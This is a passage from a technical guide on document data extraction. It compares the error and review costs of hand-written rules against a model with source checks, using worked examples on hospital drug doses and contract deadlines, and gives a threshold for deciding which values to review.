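*F*, *W* and *O* are the numbers of false fills, wrong values and omissions that remain after any review, and *R* is the number of items that people review. The formula groups wrong values with false fills because both put a false entry in the database. The error counts should come from a test on the user's own documents, since accuracy varies widely between fields. The formula excludes the cost of writing the rules or prompts, which matters less as the number of documents grows.

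**A case for rules.** Suppose a hospital extracts the dose of a blood thinner from 10,000 forms with one fixed layout. A false dose costs €500 on average because it can harm a patient. An omission costs only €2. Patients who don't take the drug have a dash in the box, so a clerk notices an empty entry and checks the form. A source check flags 300 of the model's values for review, at €2 each.

| | Rules | Model with source check |
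|---|---|---|
| False fills and wrong values | 5 × €500 = €2,500 | 15 × €500 = €7,500 |
| Omissions | 400 × €2 = €800 | 20 × €2 = €40 |
| Reviews | 0 | 300 × €2 = €600 |
| **Total** | **€3,300** | **€8,140** |

The rules make more than eleven times as many errors but cost less than half as much. Their total costs would be equal if a false dose cost €16, so the hospital can choose between them without a precise estimate of the harm.

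**A case for a model**

Suppose a company wants the cancellation deadlines from 2,000 contracts written by hundreds of suppliers. Of these contracts, 400 have no deadline. Each deadline that the extraction misses costs €200, because the contract renews automatically. A false deadline costs only €30, because a lawyer reads the clause before acting on it. Reviewing a returned value costs €5.

| | Rules | Model with source check |
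|---|---|---|
| False fills and wrong values | 20 × €30 = €600 | 60 × €30 = €1,800 |
| Omissions | 600 × €200 = €120,000 | 40 × €200 = €8,000 |
| Reviews | 0 | 200 × €5 = €1,000 |
| **Total** | **€120,600** | **€10,800** |

The company could keep the rules and have people check every contract where the rules found nothing. If all 20 errors are wrong values, there are 1,000 such contracts, 600 with a deadline and 400 without. Confirming that a contract has no deadline means reading all of it, which might cost €25. Even if the readers found all 600 deadlines, the total would be €25,600, still more than twice the cost of the model.

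The same costs determine which individual values to review. If a value has a probability *p* of being false and a reviewer would always notice, a review is worth its cost when

*p* × *c*<sub>false</sub> > *c*<sub>review</sub>, that is, when *p* > *c*<sub>review</sub> / *c*<sub>false</sub>.

For the doses, the threshold is 2/500, or 0.4%, so the hospital should review any value with even a slight sign of trouble. For the deadlines, it is 5/30, or about 17%. *p* has to come from checked examples rather than from a model's score, because far more than 10% of GLiNER spans with a score of 0.9, for instance, may be wrong.
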